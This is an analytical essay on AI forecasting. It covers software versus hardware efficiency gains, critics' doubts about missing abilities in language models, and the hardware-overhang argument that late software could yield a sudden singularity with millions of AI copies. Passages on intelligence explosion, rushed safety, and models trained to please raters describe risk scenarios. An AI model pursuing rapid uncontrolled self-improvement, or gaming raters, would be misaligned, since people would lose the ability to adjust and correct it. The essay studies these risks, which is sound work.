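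Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar contrast when they compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between the first and last parts of this period, methods that spread through the whole industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold, or three- to fourfold a year. Among the major developers, the smallest training run that could reach a low fixed score shrank by a factor of 50. At the frontier, however, 80 to 90 per cent of performance came from larger training runs.

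That share probably overstates the importance of hardware. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute would have risen only about thirteenfold between the midpoints of the two periods. Much of the difference must therefore come from which models happened to be in the data. With a less extreme pair, software would account for more of the improvement.

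### Why the estimates differ

*The Closing Window* (2026) notes that published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for training range from threefold to sixtyfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated that this disagreement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate itself on fixed hardware.

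Even estimates that agree may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, and argues that the match is a coincidence. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third the cost of running one.

The rate also varies with the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of computing power in the main phase of training, before fine-tuning. On four of six tests, the best score attainable with the same computing power barely changed over time. In mathematical reasoning it kept rising, a difference that an average over many tests can hide.

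The answer also depends on whether better training data counts as better software. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two have broadly similar designs, so better algorithms alone are unlikely to explain such a large gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gain came from better training text. Developers now filter web pages carefully and have models write additional examples. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

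In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined old and new model designs with old and new training text to compare how much each contributed to progress. The old text was a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The new text came from a 2025 collection drawn from the whole web and filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Most of the gain came from the text, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. An earlier comparison, cited by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the choice of text had a smaller effect, with most historical web collections within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

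Better training text lets the same hardware produce a more capable system, so in forecasting it counts as a software improvement. It does not solve the problem Lanier and Allen had in mind, though, because it leaves the learning procedure unchanged.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The usual definition of effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with experiments instead of historical records. They replaced the newer components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss.

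Most of the components individually saved less than a factor of two. The researchers then measured the whole set together, including the change from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was 7.9-fold because some of the improvements overlap. Even when the researchers included rough figures from other studies for the innovations they had not tested, the total was less than 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated 22,000-fold.

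They found most of the missing progress when they varied the size of the training run. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. The gap widens in larger runs because the LSTM's loss falls more slowly as computing power increases.

The gap keeps growing because the new method's advantage increases with computing power, even if nobody improves the method. Suppose the avoidable loss is proportional to C^(−0.08) with an old method and C^(−0.10) with a new one, where C is computing power, measured in units that make the two losses equal at C = 1. To match the old method's loss at C, the new one needs only C^0.8, so it is C/C^0.8 = C^0.2 times as efficient. It is therefore 10 times as efficient at 100,000 units and 100 times as efficient at ten billion.

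Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to the largest typical training runs of 2023, about 10²² FLOP. They estimated that at this size, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, which also helps more in large runs, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400-fold, or about a doubling of efficiency every year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, 88 per cent of the progress depended on the size of the training run.

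The weakness of this calculation is that it extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a small error in the slope would greatly change the 2023 figures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had tested whether the slopes of the scaling laws changed over time and judged the effect negligible. It did so by fitting formulas to published results, in which methods and sizes changed together. Gundlach and colleagues could vary them separately, which makes their small-scale result more convincing than their estimate for 2023.

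If this is right, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains ever larger Transformers and adds one improvement that doubles efficiency at every scale. Its models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Compared with an LSTM, however, they become about 63 per cent more efficient every year, so the company could report rapid algorithmic progress for years without inventing anything new.

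### What a hardware slowdown would do to software

If much of the gain from better algorithms appears only as training runs get larger, a halt in hardware growth would slow software progress too. Forecasters often treat the two as independent, so that if one fails, the other still provides some growth. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found to work at any size amount to about 9 per cent a year between 2012 and 2023, much less than the roughly 41 per cent a year of Moore's Law. By this measure, routine improvements to algorithms lagged behind chips, and software as a whole kept ahead because of one major invention, the Transformer, and because companies could afford to train larger and larger versions of it.

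Slower hardware growth would also make the next such invention harder to find. A method that works very well in a very large run may do no better than its rivals in a small one, or even do worse, so researchers who can't afford large experiments might discard it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this dependence in a formula. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, then capability is

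min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling only A changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. Doubling T as well raises capability to 400, whereas with the old algorithms it would have risen only to 200. Under this formula, even a brilliant automated researcher could achieve little until somebody built more computers.

The same work offers a more hopeful explanation of the evidence. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have the computing power for them. If computing power stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of a fixed amount. No one knows how successful they would be, because the field has had little reason to try.

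Recent experience gives this view some support. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same underlying model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months improved its products only through later stages of training. These included reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Epoch AI also describes a year in which capabilities improved though training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than effects of size do. But reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computing power, and OpenAI was increasing the amount it used. The episode is therefore good evidence that progress can continue through a pause in one kind of scaling, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the total supply of computing power stopped growing.

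### Vinge's symptoms

In a 2007 talk, Vinge listed signs by which people might recognise the Age of Failed Dreams. Nearly twenty years later, we can check several of them.

Vinge expected projects that tried to exploit more powerful hardware to fail more and more spectacularly. He had in mind failures so complete that the only option was to walk away. The nearest example among language models is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines had declared scaling dead the previous autumn, and that the release, which many people found disappointing, seemed to confirm it. GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size, but it worked, and it had the highest score of any model in the last period that Mertens and colleagues studied. OpenAI then found cheaper ways to improve its models, and SemiAnalysis reports that it later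 fixed its problems with large-scale training. The public record does not contain a growing series of such disasters among the leading language models, though it may be too favourable, because companies have little reason to publicise training runs that they abandon.

Vinge also expected people to own enormous databases without the software to exploit them properly. The record contradicts this, since developers have found a use for much of the text on the web, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training datasets have grown from billions to trillions of data points.

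His whole sequence depends on falling demand for advanced hardware, but demand has risen steeply. When training compute grows fivefold a year and chips improve 1.4-fold, developers have to find the remaining factor of about 3.5 elsewhere. They can run the chips for longer or use them more efficiently, but most of it has to come from buying or renting more of them. Spending on the largest training runs has therefore grown much faster than the technology has improved. Mertens and colleagues describe a continuing race to invest in computing infrastructure, which they attribute to companies needing more computing power than their rivals in order to lead. Customers who could not make use of better hardware would not behave like this. However, high spending proves only that investors expect software to make good use of the machines, and they can be wrong about future returns.

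In Vinge's sequence, falling demand then stops chips from improving, but chipmakers do not lack customers now. A slowdown in ordinary processors would also not necessarily affect AI. In his USENIX talk of April 2005, Vinge said that simple, regular hardware, including signal processors, would keep improving. The chips that train AI models are similarly regular, consisting largely of identical units for multiplying and adding.

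Cost is the more serious threat to hardware growth. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest models would use roughly 3,000 times as much as today's, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. At Moore's Law rates, chips would improve only about sixfold in five years, so developers would have to make up the remaining factor of more than 500 mostly with more chips and the electricity to run them. Gundlach and colleagues name energy, the semiconductor supply chain and regulation as possible limits, and Mertens and colleagues expect that frontier progress may slow significantly if computing power cannot keep growing at its past rate. The measurements therefore suggest that the greater danger is the reverse of the one Vinge described: hardware may become too expensive to multiply, which would then slow software.

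## What might today's methods still be unable to do?

Today's methods might keep getting more efficient, and better at everything they already do, without ever producing some ability that human-level intelligence needs.

For this objection to succeed, a critic has to name an ability, show that current systems lack it, and explain why larger or better-trained versions would lack it too. The abilities critics most often name are learning from few examples, continuing to learn after training, working reliably on long tasks, and exercising judgement where success is hard to score. The explanation is usually the weakest part, because developers have often added a missing ability within a year or two.

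### Learning from few examples

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks machines need far more experience than people do to learn something new. In an October 2026 talk in Seoul, covered in IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepts that language models do well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. Most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict, and he thinks AI will need "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave and what their own actions will cause. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to build them at his start-up, AMI, so his criticism of language models also supports his own company's approach.

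LeCun's other argument is a calculation, which he gave in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* that November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At three bytes each, that is up to about 100 terabytes. By the age of four, a child has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second:

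16,000 × 3,600 × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes.

A small child has therefore taken in as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Raw data is a poor measure of useful information, though. What a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, and children born blind become intelligent without any visual data. The calculation also weakens the driving example. If a teenager has spent sixteen years learning how objects move, driving lessons are more like a final adjustment to a trained system than training from scratch. Few leading systems are now limited to text, either. GPT-4 trained only on text, but according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*, the models behind every major chatbot are now multimodal, meaning they also handle material such as images. LeCun's point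 about unpredictability is harder to answer, because adding pictures to the training data does not make the world more predictable.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, directly measures how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. It is a set of small, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The games rely only on basic concepts, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and designs its tests to measure how far AI is from that.

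Two months before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) claimed that the reasoning of the best models was "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", meaning that they reasoned well only about things their training had covered. The first scores fitted this claim. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. Then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent with a different set-up.

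Using this second set-up, Astra finished 96 per cent of the levels in fewer moves than the median human tester. Researchers can no longer say that AI is bad at learning from little experience, at least in games of this kind. However, ARC Prize counted moves rather than computation. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, and the model had trained on a vast amount of data before its first move.

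ARC Prize also found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand. This looks much like a world model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs world models made of explicit symbols. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, a post he called very tentative, Marcus (2026) welcomed the result as a vindication and described Astra as a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

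We cannot answer that question from the games because they are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize gives this as a reason why even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. A driver, by contrast, has to deal with pedestrians who might step into the road. Astra's success therefore does not resolve LeCun's doubts about unpredictable surroundings.

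A system may also be able to do well on the test without much general ability. ARC Prize runs a competition for open-source programs that work without an internet connection. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56 per cent in the December results, ten points more than Astra's lower score. The comparison is rough because the two may not have faced the same hidden games. But if a program built for one competition can do this well, a high score alone cannot show that a system would learn equally well outside such games.

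### Learning continually after training

After training a language model, developers normally stop changing its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. The model can still use its context, the text it is working with at the time, but doing a job one day doesn't make it more skilled the next. People keep learning as they work. An AI system with this ability, called continual learning, could remember a mistake it made 200 days ago and avoid repeating it.

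Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* calls the lack of continual learning a huge gap in current AI. Developers partly make up for it by saving notes in text files and adding the relevant ones to the model's context. The results are often clumsy. In one example, Claude's memory system led it to end an answer about fruit flies by connecting them to the user's job search.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how much memory matters. A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between steps. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from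 a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none".

An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI ran it with similar memory settings. A fair comparison of the two models is therefore 7.8 against 62.7 per cent, or perhaps 38.3 against 99.9, rather than the widely quoted 7.8 against 99.9. François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test but accepted general settings available to all the developer's customers.

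Much of the apparent inability to learn was thus an inability to remember, which engineers largely fixed for these games without inventing a new way of learning. A job that lasts months is harder, because the record of it may outgrow any context and some skills, such as an experienced editor's judgment of prose, are difficult to write down.

Developers could instead keep adjusting the model's numbers while it works, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same numbers for many tasks, so changes that help with a new task can ruin its performance on an old one. Rich Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is one of the main arguments for relying on computing power, thinks language models amount to only about a quarter of intelligence. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have a stake in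 both claims, because they have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

Continual learning is the easiest to confirm of the abilities critics say are missing, since developers say openly that their models' parameters stay fixed after training. It is less clear that human-level AI needs it. A company can collect the lessons of a year's work and train its next model on them, so that every copy of that model has them at once. This is slower than learning on the job, and it may not work for knowledge that matters only to one office or one customer.

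### Reliability over long tasks

Small error rates add up over long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures this effect with what it calls a time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

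METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days. At that rate, they would have reached roughly eight hours by March 2026. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that month and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours.

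But few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. To see how much difference a higher standard makes, suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If h is its 50 per cent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/h).

Under this formula, a model that succeeds 50 per cent of the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes. Real models need not follow the formula, but it shows how a system can be both impressive and unreliable.

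Whether this is a lasting obstacle depends on how the mistakes change as models improve. If all the horizons double together every 170 days, the 80 per cent horizon reaches 16 hours about nine months after the 50 per cent horizon does, and the 99 per cent horizon gets there nearly three years after. In that case, demanding more reliability only delays useful AI. But some mistakes may come from misunderstandings that better models would still have. Success might then level off at, say, 90 per cent even on short tasks, and the 99 per cent horizon would never reach 16 hours. Marcus's question about robustness is partly about which of these is true.

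METR's measurements can't yet show whether today's methods can handle long tasks. Redwood Research warned in 2025 that the existing tasks might not measure horizons beyond about eight hours, and METR itself said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To extend the range to a month, researchers would need many month-long tasks, skilled people to do them, and a clear way to judge success. Redwood Research thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it reached 80 per cent reliability on month-long tasks, and no current test comes close to measuring that.

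Tests of office work give some reason for doubt. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists OpenAI's own figures for the model: 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating a process with several steps. With the right harness, Astra is nearly perfect at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, but it fails more often than not at automating a workflow. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing within six months, so the AutomationBench score is evidence of a current weakness rather than of a limit.

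### Judgement where success is hard to score

Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success. A computer can test programs or check answers to sums thousands of times an hour. It can't similarly check whether a research question was worth asking or whether a company should have entered a new market. The results may take years to appear, and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Developers can ask people or other models to rate such decisions, but this may train a model to make decisions that raters like rather than good ones.

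Today's methods can solve very hard mathematical problems when success is easy to score. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 per cent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). About fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent. Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

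In this test, however, a mathematician has already chosen each problem, made sure it has an answer and provided a way to check the answer. Much of the skill in research is finding a question that is both important and possible to answer, and a model could score 100 per cent on this test without any of that skill.

Pathways AI argues that developers have worked hard to make reinforcement learning useful beyond tasks with checkable answers, with little success so far. It finds that models are very uneven even in software engineering, with "sub-intern level judgement" in many areas. This is an observer's impression rather than a measurement, but it agrees with Marcus's expectation that Astra would do best where a computer can verify the answers.

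Marcus has a broader test in mind, based on a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024 about whether AI would be able to do ten difficult tasks. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. In reply, Marcus estimated that Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) adds that he objected to announcing AGI without first defining it. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", so a few excellent test scores would not be enough to meet its definition.

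Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has moved further from the sceptics. He once told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about a decade away. In October 2026, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he wrote that the most advanced systems can finish in weeks work that might have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years. He added that most professionals still see only a modest benefit. Karpathy has worked at Anthropic since May, so he may know more about these systems than outsiders, but he also has an interest in their success.

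He attributed much of this difference to access, since he thought only about 5,000 people could use the best systems. AI's lack of judgement could also explain it, if AI helps most in the few jobs where a computer can check the work. Karpathy's own experiment fits either explanation. La Nación's *Del Rubik al cerebro ampliado con la IA* (2026) reports that he left an AI agent working unsupervised on one of his projects for two days. It ran more than 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. An agent can work this way without human judgement if each experiment produces a number that shows whether the change helped. If access is the main problem, the benefits should spread to other professions as the best systems become widely available.

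Karpathy's main worry was that people cannot check the work fast enough. He mentioned 722 manuscripts on frontier mathematics, which mathematicians may spend a long time studying. Even in mathematics, judging whether a result is correct and important can take much longer than producing it.

The evidence of 2026 overturned claims about unfamiliar puzzles, hard mathematics and programming tasks lasting several hours, all of which a computer can score. Doubts about judgement remain partly because judgement is hard to test, so a model might acquire it some time before anyone could prove it. The critics disagree about the remedy. LeCun wants world models, Marcus wants explicit symbols, and Sutton wants agents that never stop learning. But all three propose ways to build intelligent machines, so even if they are right about language models, their arguments support a delay of unknown length rather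 than a permanent failure of software.

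## Would late software prevent a singularity or make it more sudden?

If the software for human-level AI is late, hardware may keep improving in the meantime. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that this would make the eventual singularity more abrupt, because the longer the software took, the more computing power would be ready to run it.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a version of the hardware argument with definite dates. According to this version, cheap human-level processing power will arrive within several decades, the software will probably follow within two decades, and human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Critics such as Lanier and Chalmers attacked the step from hardware to software.

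### How closely AI followed hardware

To test that step, Shulman and Sandberg looked at how much AI had gained from faster machines in different fields. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, reported that the link was "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many fields. Better hardware had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. It had also helped indirectly, as the spread of computers led more clever people to study computer science. But better software often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

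Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, had claimed nearly the opposite, that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. Both claims can be true of different fields, since some problems mainly need more calculation and others need a new idea. Shulman and Sandberg's evidence predates the success of large neural networks. Training has since turned extra computing power into better performance much more reliably than programming by hand did, so AI progress is probably more closely tied to hardware now than it was in 2010.

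They attributed the weak link to what they called serial bottlenecks. AI depends on algorithmic inventions, which are rare and often build on one another, so a larger workforce does not produce them much faster. In Sandberg's example, 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also have to design and run each experiment and wait for the result before moving on. If this is right, progress in AI will be slow and intermittent, and may be hard to predict.

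### Early and late arrival

If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the hardware its project can pay for, because researchers will have tried to build it as soon as they could afford a big enough computer. Little hardware will be left to run a second copy. The AI can help design its successors, but at first its total output can grow only as fast as new hardware arrives.

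If the software comes late, hardware will have passed the human level years earlier, and whoever completes the program can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. This is a hardware overhang, which AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines as a situation where there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software exists. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

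For example, suppose that in some year a project can just afford to run one copy of a human-level AI, and that the hardware a dollar buys doubles every two years. If the software is ready, the project can run one copy that year, two copies two years later and 32 after ten years. If the software arrives twenty years late, hardware has doubled ten times, and the same budget runs

2^(20/2) = 1,024 copies

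at once. The result is sensitive to the rate of improvement. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the historical improvement in the cost-effectiveness of AI chips is about 30 per cent a year, which would give about 190 copies after twenty years.

The project with early software could also run 1,024 copies in year twenty, and they would probably be better, since its AI would have spent two decades improving itself. The delay therefore doesn't increase the number of copies, but it does remove the twenty years in which that number would have grown slowly enough for people to adjust.

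Sandberg considered this dangerous. After decades of disappointment, most societies would be unprepared, and there would be little time to make the AI docile. The large advantage of being first would also tempt developers to compromise on safety. He suggested preparing institutions in advance, or even deliberately slowing Moore's Law, but admitted that few people would maintain expensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. He also suggested speeding up work on simulating human brains, so that a different kind of singularity might come before the overhang grew too large. But if the neuroscience took longer than the hardware, the first simulated brain would have an overhang too.

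### If the hardware stops improving

The late case assumes that hardware keeps improving after it reaches the human level. In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, improvement stops because customers who can't use faster machines stop paying for them. If hardware in the example stopped improving after six years, the project could run eight copies, whether the software was ten years late or a hundred. A singularity could then be late and smooth if software was bad enough to discourage investment in chips but someone still solved the problem eventually.

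Stagnant hardware does not rule out an overhang, because a better algorithm can make old machines sufficient. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post by hippke on the AI Alignment Forum, measures this in chess. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a desktop processor from 1994. Ordinary computers were therefore powerful enough before Deep Blue won, and lacked only the software.

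Chess nevertheless followed the early pattern. The first program to beat the world champion ran on a very expensive machine, and cheap machines caught up later as chips and algorithms improved. Chess programs based on neural networks also did worse on slow hardware than classical ones, so old machines may have less unused potential for today's AI.

### Would a thousand copies do the work a thousand times faster?

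Shulman and Sandberg's two main claims are in tension. They attributed the delay to extra researchers doing little to speed up invention, but their sharp singularity depends on extra copies of the AI speeding it up a great deal. If 10,000 people can't do ten years' work in one, a thousand artificial researchers may not be able to either.

A standard formula for dividing work among processors, Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. Suppose a share s of a research programme has to be done in sequence, and n workers divide the rest equally. The programme then takes

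s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one worker would need. If s is 10 per cent, a thousand workers finish about 9.9 times as fast as one. A million workers would be only ten times as fast, so the next 999,000 copies would be almost worthless for this purpose.

More hardware can also make AI systems think faster, whereas organisations can't speed up their human staff in this way. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking in total. In the programme above, 900 copies working at human speed would be about ten times as fast as one person. Thirty copies working at 30 times human speed would be about 230 times as fast, because they would also do the sequential part 30 times as fast. They could finish ten years of one person's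 work in 16 days.

But this assumes that the sequential part consists of thinking. If it consists of waiting for an experiment, faster thinking doesn't shorten it, and the gain falls back to about tenfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a frontier model can take three months or more, that some problems must be solved in sequence, and that researchers working side by side may duplicate one another's efforts. Experiments also need computing power, which further limits automated research. An overhang can therefore suddenly increase the amount of research labour without speeding up discovery by as much.

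To argue for a large effect, Chan and colleagues suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That is plausible, but cutting a team to a tenth of its size can do more harm than making it ten times larger does good, because a laboratory with too few people leaves obvious ideas untested, while one with far too many has to look for less promising work.

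Even if research hardly accelerated, the sudden arrival of many human-level workers would still change the economy. *Counting AGIs* compares adding a hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, to nearly doubling the full-time US workforce. Such a change could be very sudden without being an intelligence explosion.

### One insight or many steps

Late software would make a singularity most sudden if a single missing insight turned useless software into human-level AI. If software instead improves in small steps, people buy it along the way. Programs that can do a tenth of an office worker's job, and later half of it, take up some of the hardware. By the last step, most of the machines are already in use and society has had some experience with AI.

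Recent AI has developed more like this. Chan and colleagues describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They also cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. That is a fast increase, but not a jump from no automation to complete automation.

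The singularity could still be sudden even if software improves in small steps. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes feedback that could make improvements accelerate once AI did all the research, without a sudden jump in ability. This acceleration depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next, and it could happen whether the software arrives early or late.

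### How much hardware is waiting now?

Shulman and Sandberg's argument did not allow for how machine learning has changed the case where software arrives early. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained its first human-level AI would already own enough hardware to run many copies.

*Counting AGIs* recounts the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate of how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the machines that trained it. He assumed that training had taken 3 × 10²⁵ calculations over 115 days, or about 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. Producing one token takes about 10¹² calculations, so the same machines could produce three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies each producing ten a second. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, would need a hundred times the computing power to train but only ten times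 as much to run, so its makers could run three million copies. Even the first human-level AI might therefore exist in many copies, although GPT-4 was far from human level and a more capable system may have to produce many more tokens to do the same job.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) allows for this by comparing how many tokens AI and people need for their work. OpenAI's machines could generate roughly 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at about 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's capacity would equal that of 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do work that would take a person a day, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per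 cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The figure of 7 million covers only tasks that AI can already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. Dividing the company's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers. Chan and colleagues used the token method with a test of AI research tasks and estimated between 2 million and 200 million researchers for a single developer, assuming that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. Their estimate follows Epoch AI's approach, so it is not independent confirmation. Even if a human-level AI needed a hundred times as many tokens as Epoch AI assumed, OpenAI could still run 70,000 copies, compared with the roughly 10,000 people that all the frontier laboratories together employed.

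The present therefore resembles the late case in the number of copies and the early case in the shortage of chips. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that computing power was in tight supply and that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. However, frontier developers do not use all the world's AI hardware. OpenAI had perhaps 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. If OpenAI had obtained all the rest, it could have run seven to ten times as many copies. This reserve is substantial but much smaller than the thousandfold one in the twenty-year example, and other companies were already using most of it.

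The fact that chips are already in use offers only limited protection against a sudden change, because many of them run less capable AI that a developer could replace with a better model without building new machines. Suppose the critics are right that language models lack something essential, such as the ability to go on learning, and someone discovers how to add it at little extra cost. Data centres built for today's models could soon run millions of human-level AI workers. The developer's main loss would be the income from the older services, which the new system could probably earn back.

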